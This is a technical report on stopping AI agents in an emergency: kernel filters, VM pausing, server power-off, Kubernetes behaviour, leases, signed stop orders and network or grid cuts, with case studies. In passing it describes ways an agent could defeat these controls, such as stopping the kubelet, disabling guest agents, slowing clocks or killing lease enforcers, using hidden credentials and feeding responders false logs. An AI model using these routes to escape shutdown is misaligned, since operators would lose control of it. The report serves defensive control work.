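Linux's system-call filter is seccomp. A process installs a filter on itself, and its child processes inherit it, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. In practice, the program that launches the agent installs the filter before starting the harness. An unprivileged launcher must also give up the ability to gain new privileges, for itself and its children.

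The filter can allow a system call, log it and then allow it, refuse it with an error, or end the process. If several filters apply, the strictest outcome takes effect, so an agent that adds filters can only tighten its restrictions. A process that the filter ends has a different exit code from one that an operator ends with SIGKILL, so investigators can tell whether the filter or an operator stopped it.

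The filter can also pass a call to a separate supervisor program and hold the agent until the supervisor replies. An operator could set the supervisor to reject every call it receives, which comes close to turning a standing limit into a stop. If no supervisor is connected, the call fails.

Seccomp is most useful for removing dangerous abilities that the agent never needs, such as loading new code into the kernel. The Linux kernel documentation states that system-call filtering "isn't a sandbox". Seccomp is poorly suited to judging ordinary work because the filter can read the numbers in a system call but cannot follow pointers, which are references to data stored elsewhere in memory. File names and network addresses reach the kernel through pointers, so a filter can detect that an agent wants to open a file, but not which file.

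An operator also cannot use seccomp to impose a new filter on an agent that is already running. The administrator has to choose the rules before launch, and if they are too loose, the operator has to use a different control to stop the agent.

#### Security hooks

The kernel has a second set of checkpoints, called security hooks, just before it carries out sensitive operations. By then, it has identified the file or connection the request concerns, so a check at a hook can distinguish between requests that a seccomp filter cannot.

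Administrators can attach their own checks to these hooks with eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, which verifies each one before loading it. *LSM BPF Programs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, gives an example check that refuses any attempt to change the permissions of a process's heap, the memory where it keeps working data. The refused process receives an error but keeps running and can try something else.

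Unlike a seccomp filter, a hook program can take effect on a running system. An operator could prepare one that stops the agent's group from opening new connections or starting new programs, and load it when an alarm sounds. That would suit an alarm that might be false, since the agent's existing work would survive. The effect on files and connections that were already open would depend on which hooks the program covered.

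Only a privileged user can attach or detach a hook program. The control therefore works well as a minimum safeguard against ordinary accounts, but an administrator can remove it.

#### Outgoing network traffic

The kernel's packet filter, or firewall, can drop outgoing traffic based on its destination, the account that sent it or the sender's control group. The safest standing limit blocks all traffic except to the few addresses the agent needs. To carry out an emergency stop, an operator adds a rule that blocks all of the agent's traffic.

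Many firewalls accept traffic on existing connections before they check any other rule, because that is faster. If the operator adds an emergency rule to block the agent's traffic below that point, the agent cannot open new connections but can keep using its old ones. The operator has to put the emergency rule first or close the existing connections too.

A complete network block leaves every process running. An agent that depends on a remote model cannot make new decisions, but a script it has already started can keep deleting local files. Many programs also retry after a network failure, so an interrupted upload may resume by itself once the operator lifts the block.

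An agent with administrator rights in a virtual machine can remove rules from that machine's own firewall, but normally not rules that the hypervisor applies to the machine's virtual network card. A short list of permitted addresses is only as safe as the services at those addresses.

### Pausing or ending a virtual machine

A hypervisor can stop an entire virtual machine without help from any software inside it. On Linux hosts, administrators often do this through libvirt, a set of management tools with a command-line program called virsh, whose command names can be misleading.

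The `suspend` command pauses the machine immediately, according to Red Hat's *Shutting off, Shutting down, Rebooting, and Forcing a Shutdown*. The machine keeps its memory but uses no processor time, reads nothing from its disk and sends nothing over the network until an administrator resumes it. Suspending is probably the best first response to a serious but uncertain alarm, because it halts every program in the machine at once, including any that the agent has hidden in a background service, and loses nothing. However, Red Hat warns that suspending a "transient" machine, one with no stored configuration, deletes it, so operators need to check in advance which kind they have.

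The `managedsave` command writes the machine's memory to a file on the host and then shuts the machine down. The file is at least as large as the machine's memory, according to IBM's *Terminating a virtual server*. Saving a machine with 64 gigabytes of memory would take about a minute at one gigabyte a second. The file is excellent evidence because it contains everything the agent had in memory.

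Saving the machine's state also carries a risk because, according to libvirt's *managedsave* documentation, the next start command resumes the machine from that state. An investigator who started it to look around could set the agent going again in the middle of its last action. IBM notes that the machine may come back either running or paused, depending on its state before the save and the options used. Pausing the machine before saving it should keep the agent from resuming by accident, and blocking its network before restarting it would add a second safeguard.

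The `destroy` command immediately stops a virtual machine and frees the resources it was using (libvirt, *destroy*). Despite the name, it does not erase the disk. Red Hat's *Removing and Deleting a Virtual Machine* warns that the command can corrupt the machine's files and recommends it only when nothing else works. But Berrange, in *what does "virsh destroy" really*, compares it to pulling out a power plug and expects the machine to restart without trouble 99% of the time.

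Berrange's figure is an offhand estimate, but it shows why both views can be reasonable. A 1% risk of a damaged disk is acceptable when stopping one dangerous agent, but if an operator destroyed 10,000 machines because of a false alarm, about 100 of them might not restart properly. IBM's *destroy* describes a gentler option, in which virsh first tries to shut the machine down properly and forces it off only if it doesn't respond within a reasonable time. The same command works on a machine that is already paused, so an operator can pause first and decide later whether to destroy it.

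All of these stops work from outside the virtual machine, whereas an ordinary shutdown request relies on the operating system inside to carry it out. QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines, accepts commands that act on the machine itself. It also offers a helper called the guest agent, through which the host can communicate with the operating system inside. An AI agent with administrator rights in the machine could disable this helper, so an emergency stop should use the commands that act on the machine itself.

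A flaw in the hypervisor might let a program break out of its virtual machine, and anyone with the hypervisor administrator's password can resume a virtual machine that someone else has paused. The hypervisor also can only pause a whole virtual machine, so if the agent shares one with a company's payroll system, pausing the agent also pauses payroll.

### Switching off the physical machine

The management controller can switch off a server even if its operating system has crashed or an intruder has taken it over. The controller has its own network address, where an administrator can send a Redfish request specifying the kind of reset. The controller then carries out that reset. Lenovo's *POST* documents this procedure for the company's servers.

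The type of reset determines whether shutdown depends on the server's operating system. "GracefulShutdown" has the same effect as a short press of the power button, and Lenovo warns that the operating system may respond differently or take no action, depending on its configuration. DMTF specifies that "ForceOff" corresponds to holding the power button down for four seconds. Only ForceOff can belong to a runtime floor, because it does not wait for the operating system.

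A ForceOff erases the server's working memory but not its disks, though it carries the same risk of half-finished writes as destroying a virtual machine. It also stops every virtual machine on the server, whoever owns it. DMTF notes that some components may still receive auxiliary power even though the server reports its state as "Off". The management controller needs this power so that the server can be switched on again remotely.

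The server may also restart by itself. A Redfish setting controls whether it always starts, always stays off or goes back to its last state when mains power returns. A server set to always start would resume work after the next power cut, despite the stop order. A server can also wake at a time set on its internal clock. Responders should therefore set the power policy to "AlwaysOff" and check for scheduled starts. If a server restarts unexpectedly, Redfish can report the cause, and DMTF lists the power policy, the clock and a remote command as separate causes.

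The management controller is itself a risk, because anyone who obtains its password can turn a stopped server back on or switch off a healthy one. Administrators therefore usually put these controllers on a separate network. The passwords need the same protection. If the secrets that OpenAI's agents read in July had included a management password, it would have exposed the lowest layer of control over the servers.

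#### The same word for different stops

The vocabulary of these tools could cause confusion in an emergency. In virsh, "suspend" leaves a machine powered and its contents in memory. In Redfish, "Suspend" writes the contents to disk and cuts the power, while "Pause" does what "suspend" does in virsh. An official who read in a log that an operator had "destroyed" a machine might believe that the model's weights no longer existed, when they were still on the disk.

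A stop order is safer if it describes the required result, because an order to "suspend" the system leaves too much to interpretation. For example, the order could require that no program run on the machine, that the disk and memory be preserved as evidence, and that nobody restart the machine without written approval. The operator can then choose commands that produce this result on the available equipment.

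### A coding agent on a customer's virtual machine

Suppose that a software company rents a virtual machine from a cloud provider and uses it to run a coding agent. The harness runs in its own control group, under an account without administrator rights. It calls a model hosted by an AI developer. At 11:50 one morning, the company discovers that the agent has been copying real customer records into its test data. By then, four things are under way:

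- The harness is waiting for the model's next answer.
- Several test programs that the harness started are running on the virtual machine.
- The machine's scheduler is due to run a script at noon, which the agent wrote to upload the test results.
- An automated build is running at a separate code-hosting company. The agent triggered it at 11:45 by uploading its code, and it will publish the test data when it finishes.

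The table shows what would happen if the company used each control alone.

| Control | Harness | Test programs | Noon script | Remote build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor limit on the group | Continues | Continue, slower | Runs | Continues |
| SIGKILL to the harness | Ends | Continue | Runs | Continues |
| Freezing the group | Halts | Halt | Runs | Continues |
| Killing the group | Ends | End | Runs | Continues |
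| Security hook refusing the group new programs and connections | Continues, but can start nothing new | Continue, but can start nothing new | Runs | Continues |
| Blocking all of the machine's outgoing traffic | Continues without the model | Continue | Runs, but cannot upload | Continues |
| Pausing the virtual machine | Halts | Halt | Does not run | Continues |
| Destroying the virtual machine | Ends | End | Stays on disk | Continues |
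| Powering off the physical server | Ends | End | Stays on disk | Continues |

Seccomp does not appear, because the company cannot add a filter at 11:50. A filter installed at launch would still apply, but it could hardly have prevented the incident. The agent needed to read files and use the network to do its job, and copying customer records requires the same system calls.

None of the controls on the agent's group will stop the noon script, because the scheduler will start it. A security hook covering the whole machine could stop it, and so could the company's administrator by deleting the scheduled task, but somebody would first have to find out that the task existed. Pausing the machine prevents the noon run even if nobody knows about the task. Destroying the machine does too, but the script stays on the disk and may run on schedule after a restart.

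If the model's answer arrives while the harness is frozen, the machine's kernel will hold it. If the company later releases the group, the harness may read the answer and carry out whatever the model proposed at 11:50. Before releasing a frozen agent, an operator should decide whether its next action is acceptable, and kill the agent if that is unclear.

In every row, the hosted model keeps serving its other users. The agent's request may stop when the AI developer's server notices the broken connection, or the model may finish an answer that nobody will read. To be sure that no other copy of the harness can use the model, the company has to revoke the agent's access key or ask the AI developer to refuse it.

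The remote build is the most urgent problem, and no control on this host affects it. Someone has to cancel it at the code-hosting service and revoke the credentials it uses. A sensible response would therefore begin with one person pausing the virtual machine while another cancels the build. The company can then revoke the agent's other credentials, save the machine's memory and copy its disk before deciding whether to destroy it.

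The company may not control all of these switches. Cloud providers generally let a customer stop or delete a virtual machine, but not all offer a true pause. Customers normally have no access to the management controller, because switching off the physical server would also stop other customers' machines. If the server were switched off, the provider's control plane might restart the agent's machine on another server, a problem that concerns the whole fleet.

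If the agent had administrator rights inside the virtual machine, the company could not rely on any control that the machine's own kernel enforces. The company could still pause, power off or destroy the machine, or block its traffic at the hypervisor. This is a strong reason to give each agent its own virtual machine. The company can then let the agent install software freely and still stop it reliably without interrupting anything else.

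### What a host cannot see

The host would have had no basis for blocking the agent when it copied customer records. The kernel could detect that a process had read one file and written another, but it could not determine whether the first file described real customers or invented ones, because that depends on what the data means.

Standing limits therefore have to be based on rough substitutes. The company might cap outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day to make theft harder. But 100,000 customer records of one kilobyte each total only 100 megabytes, or 1% of the cap. A cap low enough to block that upload would interrupt ordinary work many times a day.

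Programs encrypt most internet traffic before sending it, so the host's firewall can record the destination and the amount of data but not the contents. Uploads of a bug fix and of stolen passwords to the same code-hosting service look almost identical in the firewall's records. A company can inspect the contents by routing the agent's traffic through a gateway that decrypts it. The gateway's software then evaluates the traffic, and the host's role is to block every other route out.

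On the AI developer's side, a model server usually handles requests from many users within the same processes. The kernel can kill or freeze those processes, but it cannot stop one user's request separately. The model server or the gateway in front of it must therefore be what stops a single dangerous conversation. If that software fails or an attacker takes it over, the kernel can still stop the model on that host, but this cuts off everyone the host is serving.

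Host-level controls also cannot undo what an agent has already done. A sent email stays sent, a payment stands until the bank cancels it, and a password copied to another machine works until somebody changes it, even if the operator destroys the original host. The speed of a stop matters mainly because it determines how many of these actions the agent takes first. An agent that completes a step every 20 seconds would take 90 steps in the half hour that OpenAI now allows its responders to rule out a false alarm.

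An empty control group, a shut-down virtual machine or a powered-off server confirms that particular programs have stopped, provided that the layer reporting this is still trustworthy. These checks cover only one host, so the same agent could still be running on another machine.

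## Carrying a stop order to every machine

A large AI service may run on thousands of hosts, and a stop has to work on all of them. Suppose that a company runs a coding agent on 10,000 hosts and the head of incident response decides to stop them all. The order then goes through six steps:

1. The control plane authenticates the order, checking that it comes from someone entitled to give it.
2. It selects the targets by turning "the coding agent" into a list of hosts and processes.
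3. It delivers the order to each host on the list.
4. A program on each host executes the order, for instance by killing a control group.
5. Each host confirms that the processes have ended.
6. The control plane retries the hosts that have not confirmed.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 hosts

Suppose that each host stops at the first attempt with probability 99.9%. The expected number that keep running is:

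10,000 × 0.001 = 10

If the failures are independent, the chance that every host stops is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.005%

A mechanism that works 999 times out of 1,000 on a single machine will therefore almost never stop the whole fleet on the first attempt. For a 99% chance of stopping every machine on the first attempt, each machine could fail to stop only about once in a million orders.

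Retries help a great deal if the failures are independent and temporary, such as lost messages. A second attempt reduces the expected number of hosts still running from 10 to 0.01, which gives a 99% chance that every host has stopped.

However, hosts in the same fleet often fail for the same reason. If 500 of the 10,000 have an old version of the program that receives stop orders, and this version cannot read the current format, all 500 will fail to act on the order and on every retry. Spreading hosts across several suppliers does not always prevent this. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a 2023 outage at Datadog, a monitoring company whose machines ran on three cloud providers. The machines all installed an operating-system update within the same time window, which disrupted their networking and cost the company $5 million. In an AI emergency, the agent itself may be the common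 cause if it has taken over the hosts that are supposed to stop it.

Retries also depend on an accurate inventory. If the company has 10,010 hosts but its list contains only 10,000, the control plane could report that every host has confirmed while ten continue to run. It will never retry those ten because they are not on the list. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when it found another checkpoint to shut down six days after reporting that all work with the model family had stopped.

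### How Kubernetes treats a host it cannot reach

Kubernetes is a widely used open-source control plane. Its hosts are called nodes and its units of work are called pods, each of which consists of one or more packaged programs. A program called the kubelet runs on each node, starts and stops that node's pods, and reports to the control plane.

Nodes normally register themselves, so a list of machines is fairly easy to maintain, but the list of what is running on them is less complete. According to Kubernetes' *Nodes*, the scheduler's count of the resources in use on a node omits containers that the container runtime started directly and processes outside the kubelet's control. A program that an AI agent started either way could survive an order to delete every pod.

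When an operator deletes a pod on a healthy node, the kubelet signals the pod's programs to end and, by default, kills any still running after 30 seconds, according to Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*. The operator also has to set the required number of copies to zero, or the control plane will start a replacement.

Kubernetes fails open by default when a node loses contact with the control plane. The table follows a pod on one disconnected node in a large, otherwise healthy fleet. It uses the default wait of 50 seconds given in Kubernetes' *Node Status*; Amazon's managed version waits 40 seconds.

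| Time since last contact | Control plane | Pod on the disconnected node |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 seconds | Checks the node's status every 5 seconds | Keeps running |
| About 50 seconds | Marks the node unreachable and sends it no new work | Keeps running |
| About 5 minutes 50 seconds | Marks the pod "Terminating" and starts a replacement on another node | Keeps running |
| When contact returns | Passes the deletion to the kubelet | Ends, normally within 30 seconds |

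According to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*, the kubelet cannot remove a pod until the node reconnects. A broken connection can therefore leave two copies of an agent running. The pod may also keep working for hours while its status is "Terminating," which could mislead a responder.

When a disconnection leaves at least 55% of the nodes in a zone unhealthy, Kubernetes slows its evictions (removals of pods from failed nodes) or, in small clusters, stops them. If every node is unreachable, it treats the problem as a connection fault and evicts nothing. Even at the normal rate of one node every 10 seconds, evicting the pods from 10,000 nodes would take about 28 hours. Because of these limits, nobody can stop a fleet just by disconnecting the control plane, though the limits don't apply when an operator deletes pods deliberately.

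For most businesses, programs should keep running by default when the software that manages their servers is unavailable, a property AWS calls "static stability". An online shop, for example, should not close because that software is down for maintenance. But the same default lets a dangerous agent keep running on hosts the operator cannot reach. An agent with administrator rights on a node could even break the connection itself by stopping the kubelet, because the pods keep running without it.

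Operators can make matters worse by forcing a deletion. The control plane then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the pod has stopped. According to Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods*, an operator who forces a deletion asserts that the pod will never again contact the others in its group. If the operator is wrong, the pod keeps running but no longer appears in the records that responders would search.

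Restarting a node that is cut off from the control plane can stop its work, because the kubelet must get its list of pods from the control plane and normally cannot start them again until the connection returns. A responder could do this if the node's management controller is still reachable. Static pods are an exception because the kubelet can start them without the control plane.

### Leases

A lease gives a host permission to run for a short period, and the host must keep renewing it. If renewal fails for any reason, the host stops, even if it never receives an order to stop.

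*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the mechanism for a different problem, keeping copies of files consistent across a network. It defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder certain rights over property for a limited time. In the paper's example, a workstation obtains a 10-second lease on a program file and can use its local copy during that time without checking with the file server. To change the file, the server first requests the workstation's approval. If there is no reply, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change. The server does not need to reach the workstation, because both machines have a record of when the lease ends.

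For an AI system, the property is the right to run. The issuer of the leases is part of the control plane, and a program on each host kills or freezes the agent when its lease expires. To stop the fleet, the company orders the issuer to refuse renewals. The longest that any host can then continue is:

L(1 + e) + g

Here L is the length of the lease, e is the largest fraction by which the host's clock can run slow, and g is the time needed to kill the processes. The worst case is a host that renewed just before the order. Its clock counts L seconds while slightly more real time passes, and then the kill takes another g seconds. If L is 60 seconds, g is 5 seconds and the clock loses no more than 0.1% (86 seconds a day), the limit is:

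60 × 1.001 + 5 = 65.06 seconds

Clock drift hardly matters at this scale, but network delays can. If a renewal takes 10 seconds to arrive and the host starts counting only then, the host runs 10 seconds longer. The host should count from when it sent the request.

The formula also assumes that the host enforces the lease correctly. Gray and Cheriton exclude certain "Byzantine" failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily or maliciously. A clock that runs too slowly can break their guarantee. An agent that controls the host's kernel could slow the clock or end the program that enforces the lease. The timer should therefore run in the hypervisor or another layer below any that the agent might control.

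Kubernetes also has objects called leases, which each node renews to signal to the control plane that it is running. When a lease expires, the control plane marks the node as unreachable, but its pods continue, so the lease does not limit how long a host may run.

Leases make a stop order much more likely to work, because it has to reach only the issuers that renew them, not every host. A company might have five issuers, and all of them must receive the order, because any that missed it would go on renewing leases. If each obeys with probability 99.9%, the chance that all five do is 99.5%, compared with 0.005% for 10,000 separate hosts. The company also doesn't need a complete list of hosts, as long as none can run the agent without a lease. Some hosts may still fail to enforce the expiry, so the company has to check that they have stopped. Leases also have no effect on a stolen copy of the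 weights running on somebody else's machine.

#### The cost of failing closed

An outage of the lease issuer can stop healthy systems too. An issuer that works 99.99% of the time is unavailable for about 53 minutes a year. Suppose hosts hold 60-second leases and renew them every 20 seconds. When the issuer fails, each host has at least 40 seconds left, so the whole fleet keeps running through any outage shorter than that. After 60 seconds, every host will have stopped. If the hosts kill their model servers, a two-minute outage could add another four minutes or more of downtime while the servers reload their weights. Freezing the servers instead would make recovery much faster.

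A longer lease reduces these interruptions but lets machines run longer after a stop order. With a one-hour lease, the fleet would keep running through most issuer outages, but an agent that completes a step every 20 seconds could take 180 more steps after the order, compared with about three under a 60-second lease. The company can also run several issuers so that the failure of one does not interrupt the fleet, though anyone able to disable all of them could shut down the service.

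The right choice depends on the work. An evaluation of a model's hacking ability with its safeguards off should be fail-closed, because an unnecessary interruption does little harm. A model that helps a hospital may need a longer lease and a fallback. Commercial pressure mostly favours fail-open designs. After two large outages in late 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, reviewed how its products behave when they receive bad configuration data. They now use the last working configuration where possible. Otherwise, each fails open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none.

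### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

Few public records describe anyone stopping a large fleet of AI systems in an emergency. Two well-documented failures in other industries show what can go wrong when a company has to change many machines quickly.

#### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes a routine update to the firm's automated order router. Starting on July 27, 2012, Knight installed new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one, and nobody checked the work.

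The eighth server still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a flag that had once activated this old code. In 2005, Knight had also moved the function that checked whether the old code had bought or sold enough shares. When the market opened on August 1, orders with the flag reached the eighth server, which began sending orders to the market without limit.

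Over 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

The attempted repair made things worse. Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, so the flag activated the old code on those servers too. They were trying to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. The SEC found that the engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Disconnecting the router first would have let them search for the cause without losing more money to new trades.

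Even with only eight servers, Knight had no confirmation that each was in the intended state, and its engineers wrongly assumed that the newest change was at fault. An AI company could make the same mistake if it responded to a dangerous agent by moving every host to an older version. The company should suspend the agent before trying to repair it.

#### CrowdStrike, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs partly inside the Windows kernel. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent customers a small configuration file to help detect new kinds of attack, and the file made Windows crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the file had reached 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft figure reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day,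 2024).

The immediate cause was that the file required the software to examine a 21st piece of data when the software supplied only 20, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). When the software tried to read the missing item, it went past the end of the list in memory and crashed the computer. A program that checked such files before release also expected 21 items, so it approved the file. Earlier tests had accepted any value in the 21st position and never triggered the fault.

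The failure reached so many machines because CrowdStrike did not release the file in stages. It released new versions of its main software first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it skipped that process for this kind of file so that customers could respond quickly to new threats. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first and noticed the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

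CrowdStrike withdrew the file in just over an hour, but this could not repair the computers that had already crashed. Its count of connected Windows machines had returned to about 99% of its earlier level by July 29, ten days later. A faulty stop order for AI systems could likewise leave hosts unable to receive a correction.

### A fast order or a safe one

A company preparing for an AI emergency has to plan for a stop that is too slow, as at Knight, and for a release that is too fast, as at CrowdStrike. A delay gives a dangerous agent more time, and a mistaken order can disable thousands of healthy machines.

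One answer is to separate the stop order from the software that carries it out. The company can install and update the software in stages. A few machines, called canaries, receive each new version first, and larger groups follow after a period of observation. CrowdStrike adopted this method after its outage. In an emergency, responders send only a short order that specifies the targets and a command already present on every host.

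This reduces the risk but does not remove it. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare used a kill switch for disabling faulty traffic rules. The company had used the switch several times before, and its engineers followed a written procedure, but they had never used it on a rule that called another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule, but an old bug in the code that ran next caused errors for 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare served (Cloudflare, 2025). The change spread through the network within about a minute. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident two minutes later, and the outage lasted about 25 minutes.

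Sending the stop order in stages can catch this kind of mistake. The first group should normally be the hosts that triggered the alarm, because they are the most dangerous and stopping them is justified anyway. Suppose responders stop 100 suspect hosts immediately, 1,000 more after a check, and the remaining 8,900 after a second check. If each check takes 15 seconds, the last hosts receive the order 30 seconds late, which is enough time for each agent to complete one or two more steps. But a 15-second check would have been too short to catch Cloudflare's fault. With three-minute checks, the delay grows to six minutes, or about 18 steps per agent.

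Freezing is a better compromise when the whole fleet may be dangerous. Responders can freeze every agent at once, then either kill them in stages as they learn more or lift the freeze if the alarm proves false.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges the same conflict. Its configuration system reaches 90% of the company's servers within seconds, and "the speed is a feature" when the network needs an urgent change. But the company decided it rarely needed that speed, and now releases most internal configuration changes gradually. An AI company could do the same but keep a fast path for emergency stops, with stronger checks on who may use it.

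### Protecting the stop channel

A system that can stop 10,000 hosts with one command can do great harm if an attacker gains control of it. On March 11, 2026, attackers disrupted the medical technology company Stryker after gaining access to its Microsoft systems. They reportedly used the remote-wipe feature of Stryker's own device-management software to reset connected devices, according to TechTarget's *CISA urges companies to bolster Microsoft Intune systems after Stryker cyberattack*. With that feature, they did not need to write destructive software.

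A dangerous agent might instead want to block a stop order or forge an order to resume. Leases help against blocking, since a host that receives no renewals will stop, but forgery requires a different defence.

#### Signed orders

A digital signature lets a host check who issued an order and whether anyone has altered it. The authorised person signs the order with a private key, which is a secret number. Each host has the matching public key, which can verify a signature but cannot create one. An agent that takes over a host therefore cannot use that host's public key to forge orders to other hosts.

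The signature has to cover the whole order, including the targets, the action and an expiry time. The order also needs a serial number, and hosts should reject any order numbered lower than the last one they accepted. Otherwise, an attacker could record a genuine "resume" order and resend it after the next stop.

A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. After the theft of stored secrets at OpenAI in July, a company should keep its signing keys on separate devices that its agents and ordinary servers cannot reach.

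#### Two-person approval

Requiring two signatures protects against a stolen key or one person's mistake. After the Stryker attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA advised organisations to require a second administrator's approval for high-impact actions such as wiping devices, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. Hosts can enforce the two-signature rule themselves by refusing a fleet-wide order that has only one valid signature.

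Requiring two people to approve a stop order can delay it. Suppose each approver answers within five minutes 90% of the time, independently of the others. If the policy names two particular people, both will answer in time only 81% of the time. If any two of five people can approve the order, the figure rises to about 99.95%, though a company holiday or a paging system failure would lower it by making several approvers unavailable at once.

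Not every stop needs a second signature. One responder could suspend a single group of runs, where a mistake would do little harm and delay is dangerous, while a fleet-wide kill would require two signatures. Resuming after any serious stop should also require two, because a forged or hasty restart could undo the response and waiting a few more minutes is usually safe.

Access controls can also lock out authorised staff. During both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare found that its access controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. Some of those tools also depended on services that had failed. An AI company could have the same problem if its responders relied on the model they were trying to stop, for example to search logs or operate the control plane. Cloudflare has since built backup authorisation paths for 18 important services and practised using them in a drill with more than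 200 staff. Backup paths need the same signatures and approvals as the main one, or they become the easiest way for an attacker to take control of the fleet.

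## Cutting the network, the power or the chips

Controls on hosts and fleets work only if an administrator is willing to use them and the machines still respond to commands. If an agent has taken over the machines, or the firm that runs them refuses to stop it, responders have to bypass the software. They can disconnect the data centre from the internet or cut its electricity, and some researchers want manufacturers to build a shutdown mechanism into the chips.

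### The escalation ladder

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps. Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm deploying the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
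| 2 | Disconnect the network or revoke credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
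| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operators | Many private companies have to act, and the legal powers are ill-suited or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the electrical grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

A transit provider sells a data centre its connection to the rest of the internet. An internet exchange is a site where many networks connect to one another. A colocation operator rents out space and power for other companies' servers.

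The earlier rungs might fail because the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. If each of these had an independent 10% chance, all four would coincide in one emergency out of 10,000. Colgan and colleagues argue that they are not independent, because a hostile AI would try to bring them about together. A capable system could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown and feed them false logs.

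The paper bases its case for a power cut on a fairly narrow range of emergencies, in which a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware and no developer can shut it down. One example is a licensed model that another firm has modified and runs itself. In a threat to civilisation, officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles, and in a minor incident the developer can handle the problem. Colgan and colleagues add that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can re-establish itself elsewhere faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

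### Disconnecting the network

A network cut is usually the better first step. The computers stay on, which preserves the contents of memory for investigators, and engineers can reverse a mistaken cut in minutes. Cutting the network also directly limits an escaped agent's ability to attack outside systems or copy itself to them.

The mildest version is to revoke the agent's credentials, which requires a list of them. Colgan and colleagues point out that AI agents have already acquired and used tokens and accounts their operators didn't know about. Revocation can also take effect late, because some services accept a token until it expires without checking with the issuer that it is still valid.

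A cloud provider can drop all traffic to and from the agent's internet address without knowing the agent's credentials, and other networks can do the same. But an agent that has gained access to a server elsewhere can send its traffic from there, and each new address needs a new block.

To isolate a whole data centre, responders have to involve the companies that connect it to the internet. Each network uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can deliver traffic to. If every neighbour ignores the data centre's announcements, other networks lose their routes to it. If one neighbour still accepts them, traffic normally shifts to the surviving route automatically, usually within minutes. Engineers want this in normal operation because it keeps a site online when a cable is cut.

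Suppose a data centre has ten links of 10 gigabits a second, each from a different company, and responders cut nine. Copying a one-terabyte file of weights out of the building would take 80 seconds over all ten links and about 13 minutes over the remaining one. That delay might help, but an agent needs very little capacity to send commands to servers it controls elsewhere, so the nine cuts would do almost nothing to prevent that. If each company independently had a 90% chance of complying within an hour, the chance that all ten would comply in that time would be only 35%.

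Even OpenAI's engineers missed a route out of their own research environment in July, and an outside official would know the network less well than they did. The separate network for management controllers is particularly easy to overlook. The agent may get out through it if responders leave it connected, but if they cut it, they can no longer switch the servers off remotely and somebody in the building would have to do it.

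A complete network disconnection leaves the agent running, as does a firewall block on a single host, and a model hosted in the same building can continue to make decisions for it. Responders therefore need to stop the computers after cutting the network.

### Cutting the power

No software can keep a processor running without electricity, but data centre operators have spent heavily to make sure they still have electricity if they lose grid power.

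*Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, explains how the backup works. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over instantly when the grid voltage drops. In a centralised design, each UPS typically supplies two to five megawatts from a bank of batteries. Other sites put a small battery unit of three to four kilowatts in each server rack. A third design stores energy in a spinning flywheel and uses a clutch to connect a diesel engine. The batteries only need to last until a generator starts, and it can then supply the site for as long as it has fuel.

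The effect of a power cut therefore depends on its location. If the utility opens a breaker outside the building, this automatic sequence starts and the computers keep running. If someone opens a breaker between the UPS and the racks, the computers in those racks stop at once. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off switch, intended mainly for fires, that cuts the power at this point. If the racks contain batteries, the switch must disconnect those too. Cutting power inside the building requires access to it, so this measure belongs on the fourth rung, with the operator's cooperation or a court order.

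#### Two transfers to backup power in Virginia

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons a shutdown order could fail, including the difficulty of locating the hardware, several legal and institutional uncertainties, and backup power. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, with the world's densest concentration of data centres, has had at least three large transfers to backup power since 2024. NERC's review covers the first in detail, and the grid operator and utility have published preliminary findings on the largest.

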